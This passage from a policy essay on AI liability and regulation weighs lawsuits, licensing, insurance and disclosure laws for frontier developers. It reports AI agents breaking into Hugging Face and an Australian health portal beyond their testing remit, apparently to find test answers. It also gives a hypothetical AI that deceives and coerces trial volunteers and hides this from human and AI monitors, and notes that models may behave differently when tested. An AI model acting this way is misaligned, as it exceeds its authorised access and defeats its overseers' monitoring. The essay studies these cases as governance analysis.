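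Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Embedded evaluators can report what they find, but they cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release, and they have access only because Anthropic granted it. A law could require every frontier developer to grant such access. That would give regulators much of the information they lack, and plaintiffs could use the evaluators' records to show courts what a developer knew.

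The objection that regulators cannot tell safe models from unsafe ones is stronger against licensing than against minimum standards. In Shavell's model, a regulator who sets standards only needs to understand which precautions work. Regulators may know enough to require strong security around a model, or quick reporting of accidents, long before they can certify the model as safe.

### What licensing would cost to run

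Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, but the difference is smaller for frontier AI because there are so few developers to inspect. *Certified Safe* projected that training the most capable models, which cost over $100 million when the paper appeared, would cost $1 billion by 2027. A $10 million evaluation would add 1% to that cost.

Suppose regulators examined 20 models a year at $10 million each, for a total of $200 million. Amodei thinks a swarm of rogue AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by taking over the internet. If the damage were $200 billion, the evaluations would pay for themselves by reducing the yearly chance of such an event by a tenth of a percentage point. The costs would rise if the threshold caught many harmless models, as *Certified Safe* warns it might. The calculation also assumes that the tests find real dangers, which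 depends on the quality of the regulator's information.

Delay may be a larger drawback. Amodei says that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and fears that existing agencies will hold up medicines that AI helps to discover. If each new model had to wait months for a license, its benefits would arrive later and developers in countries without licensing would gain an advantage. This is Thierer's point about unseen costs, and it applies most strongly to licensing schemes that cover many models or set no deadline for decisions.

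### Bessent and the "liability shield"

The Trump administration has favoured liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent testified to a House committee on 15 September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when creators "are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later, he accused AI companies of warning that they might destroy the world while asking for "a liability shield", and said that the government would refuse (Pringle 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*).

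Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published three days before the testimony, instead calls for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This waiver of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, would let developers agree on safety standards. People harmed by AI could still sue. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broader exemption from "antitrust liability" so that companies could slow development together, but that also concerns collusion, not accidents. Bessent objects to the waiver too, as a step towards letting a few companies shape public policy. OpenAI's policy chief said the company did not think a waiver was necessary.

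OpenAI, however, had backed a real liability shield. Wright reports that it supported an Illinois bill that would exempt developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by their models, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. According to Fortune (2026), the bill required companies to have a public safety plan, and experts thought it unlikely to pass. Bessent's accusation fits this bill much better than Amodei's essay. Shavell's model also counts against the bill, because immunity for meeting a low minimum standard can leave society worse off than either regulation or liability alone.

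Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than new rules. Their view is close to Thierer's. Their argument depends on existing law covering AI agents that act on their own, which legal experts doubt.

The administration has since softened its approach to companies that report accidents. In October 2026, its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November, the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that volunteer such reports, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident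 Reporting*, an article on a software company's website.

As Emergent describes it, the advice covers only action by agencies, so it would not stop victims from suing. The reasoning behind it resembles an argument in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) that immunity can in principle encourage companies to be open about their practices. The regulator gives up some power to punish in exchange for information. This could be worthwhile if developers would otherwise hide accidents, but not if they would have reported them anyway.

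### Disclosure laws and powers to block models

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but not to get approval for their models. These disclosure rules give regulators information without requiring them to decide which models are safe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common template that has in effect become a national standard, though they differ on audits, whistleblower protection and which agency is in charge. R Street also favours disclosure and incident reporting in some form, so Thierer's camp and the states disagree less than one might expect from the argument over federal override.

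A bill under negotiation in the US Senate would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge its decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. In mid-September 2026 the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests. In November, Amodei was still urging Congress to legislate, and his proposals now also included compulsory embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development.

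Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, limit their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission relies heavily on what they disclose. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report one incident in May 2026 and has not said whether it reported the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Unclear wording about which incidents must be reported may be part of the reason.

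## Whether lawsuits can discipline frontier AI developers

A developer's superior knowledge of its models is a reason to prefer liability only if the developer expects to pay for the harm those models cause. That expectation depends on two more of Shavell's criteria, the developer's ability to pay and the chance that it will be sued.

### How much of a catastrophe a developer would pay for

Suppose a developer has $500 billion in assets, its model could cause a catastrophe that does $5 trillion of harm, and victims would have an 80% chance of suing and winning. If the catastrophe happened, the developer would expect to pay $400 billion (80% of its assets), or 8% of the harm. A safeguard that cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $5 billion to society but only $400 million to the developer.

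The share depends heavily on the size of the disaster. For comparison, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage done by Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. With the chance of suit still at 80%, a developer would weigh these shares of the harm:

| Harm | Developer with $500 billion | Developer with $50 billion |
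|---|---|---|
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | 80% | 32% |
| $5 trillion | 8% | 0.8% |
| $16 trillion (coronavirus pandemic) | 2.5% | 0.25% |

$500 billion may overstate what some leading developers could pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) puts OpenAI's revenue at $3.7 billion in 2024, cites an estimate that it lost $5 billion that year, and gives the company's revenue projection for 2025 as $13 billion. At the projected rate, $500 billion is more than 38 years' revenue. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but much of such a valuation rests on expected growth and could vanish after a catastrophe, when victims were trying to collect. In a bankruptcy, they would also compete with suppliers and lenders.

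Trout asked which developers could meet a sudden liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many startups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask investors for more money. These findings date from mid-2025, when both companies' revenues were growing fast.

Here too, a shortage of assets weakens strict liability more than negligence. Suppose the safeguard above lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. Under strict liability, it saves the developer $400 million in expected damages. Under negligence, if courts would count the safeguard as reasonable care, it saves the whole expected payment of $4 billion (1% of $400 billion), so the developer would be willing to spend ten times as much on it. But this works only for precautions that a court would know to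 ask about.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins

The Hugging Face incident and the breach of the health portal of Medicare, Australia's public insurance scheme, show that victims can learn of a harm in very different ways.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI was testing a research model's hacking skills without the filters that normally block such behaviour. The agents had reached the internet by 26 May. On 5 July, OpenAI took offline the software they had exploited, but resumed the tests two days later. On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

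OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

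OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach at least 30 days before the victim did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an agent asked to research medical spending hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon.

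A victim in the agency's position can sue only if somebody reveals the breach, and American law does little to make developers do so. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois cover only incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore probably had no legal duty to disclose its agents' attacks on a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems. Outside researchers uncovered those attacks.

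Hugging Face knew who had attacked it but did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that a startup of about 200 people did not necessarily have the legal resources or the will to sue (Novak 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences, and called OpenAI a good partner. Shavell expects victims to bring claims against injurers they can identify, but a small company may not want to sue a powerful business partner.

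LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September, and California's attorney general followed on 16 November. LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. California wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties, give up profits from practices the state calls risky, and change how it works under a court order (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither suit seeks compensation for Hugging Face's losses. A court order about future testing is much closer to ex ante regulation than to liability, and a civil penalty need not match the harm.

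### What a plaintiff would have to prove

LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. This stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it does not prove what anyone at OpenAI knew. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST therefore alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness".

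A plaintiff suing for negligence would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused foreseeable harm, but would not have to prove knowledge. Two years before the attack, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) described a similar case in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, in which a computer worm written by a model during testing escapes and damages machines around the world. They thought a developer could plausibly be liable for the damage under existing law. California says in its complaint that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

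Much of LASST's account comes from OpenAI's own technical report and one by METR. Openness therefore made the lawsuit easier to bring, which creates the perverse incentive Ramakrishnan describes. Strict liability would reduce this problem because the plaintiff would not have to show what the developer did wrong. Porcaro wants courts to apply it by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like the use of explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable but note that courts seldom classify new activities as ultrahazardous.

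Any plaintiff would also have to prove an injury. LASST says it diverted dozens of staff hours to briefing regulators and the public. Hugging Face could presumably claim the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, but Porcaro describes the reported loss of data as fairly benign, since the agents were looking for the answers to a test. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that, according to Australia's prime minister, no personal information was believed to have been accessed. Compensation for harm this small would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size, even though the incidents revealed a much larger danger.

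### The exchange of 2024

In 2024, the legal website Lawfare published an exchange on how much the law should rely on such lawsuits. In May, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law, under which victims sue for harm, should supplement regulation. If forced to choose, they would probably prefer regulation. Weil (2024) replied in August, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, that liability should come first, with other instruments filling the gaps.

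Van der Merwe and colleagues see strengths in lawsuits. Courts can judge each case on its facts while regulators are still updating their rules, and an industry will find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency. But a final judgment can take years or decades, and most claims settle without creating precedent. A victim of online theft may never learn that the thief used AI. Liability's deterrent effect also depends on how developers see their own risks, so the companies that most underestimate the danger may build the most.

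Weil answers that legislatures could write the liability rules in advance, since developers respond to the expectation of paying. For overconfident developers, he proposes compulsory insurance, so that a more cautious insurer also has to judge the risk. He prefers strict liability because negligence law requires only established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage work that mostly benefits other people. Weil would rather reward those benefits with subsidies than by allowing developers to impose risks.

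Weil also argues that developers facing liability would probably adopt any safety rule clearly worth its cost, even if no regulator required it. This is true only if they expect to pay for most of the harm. The developer that expects to pay for only 8% of the harm from a catastrophe would reject a $1 billion safeguard worth $5 billion to society, because the safeguard would save it only $400 million. Weil recognises that existing law fails to deter the largest harms, and his case for putting liability first depends on correcting this.

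### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that could have happened but did not. A court cannot collect $1 trillion after a disaster, but it can collect a smaller sum after a lesser accident that exposed the same danger. It would do this by awarding punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the plaintiff for harm.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug has trouble finding volunteers. It deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 people seriously ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 plaintiffs, this would give each $20 million in punitive damages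 on top of the $100,000.

American law puts two obstacles in the way of Weil's proposal. Punitive damages ordinarily require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. Courts are also reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. Weil's award of $2 billion is 200 times the compensation of $10 million. At nine to one, a court could award only $90 million, less than 5% of Weil's figure. Weil says that state courts could drop the malice requirement and that legislatures could also enact his reform, but a statute would still have to satisfy the Constitution.

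The award also depends on the estimated chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to estimate well. If the jury put it at 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million, and at 2% they would rise to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen how the system failed. The jury has more evidence, but it has to agree on a figure, whereas a regulator can require a sensible precaution without one. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that expert witnesses may have close ties to the companies.

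A $2 billion award makes the developer weigh the whole risk only if deployment is certain to lead to both a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If the chance of both is one in ten, the developer expects to pay $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to raise the expected payment to $2 billion.

Weil admits that the scheme would fail if catastrophes were unlikely to be preceded by smaller warnings, because developers could then expect never to pay. It could also fail if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents did nothing to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem. The incidents of 2026 support him on the first point, since OpenAI's agents showed many warning signs before any catastrophe. But courts award punitive damages only when a plaintiff wins a claim, and Hugging Face did not bring one.

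### Insurance, shared liability and safe harbours

Under Weil's proposal, the amount of insurance a developer must carry would grow with its model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy this cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model, so the requirement resembles licensing by an insurer. Developers would pay for risk from the day of deployment, before any accident or lawsuit.

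Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Insurers can tie premiums to each policyholder's risk, monitor its behaviour, insist on safety practices or refuse cover. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic risks, because customers already punish developers for frequent, visible faults. Existing policies, however, almost always exclude losses from causes such as warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore favours mandatory insurance limited to catastrophic risks, provided by one specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own jointly.

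Insurance would add little to what the richest developers could already pay. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. For a developer with $500 billion in assets, that would raise the covered share of a $5 trillion catastrophe from 8% to only 8.3%. For a developer with $50 billion, it would raise the covered share of a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina from 32% to 45%. Insurance would therefore have to make rich developers safer mainly through monitoring, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that some researchers think insurers' influence over their customers is often overstated.

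Friedman proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its own riskiness, which a formula would estimate from figures such as computing power and revenue. Five developers with $500 billion each could pay up to $2.5 trillion, half of a $5 trillion loss. But the developer that caused the catastrophe would still lose only its own $500 billion, so its own incentive to prevent one would not increase. Any improvement in safety would have to come from pressure by its competitors, who would need to see one another's safety practices and agree on standards. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to allow this, the kind of waiver Bessent opposes. He also acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely find developers liable.

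A safe harbour protects a party from lawsuits if it meets a standard. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certification would protect developers from tort liability when customers misuse their models. The scheme could bring expertise that agencies lack and give developers clearer rules. But certifiers competing for developers' business may be tempted to set easy standards. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that such protection could "ossify" safety practices by removing the reason to exceed the standard, a warning that Shavell's model supports.

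Governments could also combine liability with compulsory testing. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model this in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where the harm an algorithm will do to others is uncertain. They find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing alone produces the best outcome. When testing is cheap, combining it with liability comes close to that outcome, even if developers cannot pay for all the harm. Tests show developers what they might have to pay for, and liability gives them a reason to act on the results. The practical difficulty, again, is that models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

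### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has already made lawsuits over defective AI easier to win. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the victim cannot show negligence, though it can usually escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge.

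The directive also eases the burden of proof. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules address the problem of obscure causes, which falls under Shavell's third criterion.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, however, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. It would probably not cover an internal research model either, since the developer has not placed it on the market. For harms that the directive does cover, member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability. But it does not require developers to carry insurance, so victims of a catastrophe could still collect only what the developer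 was able to pay.
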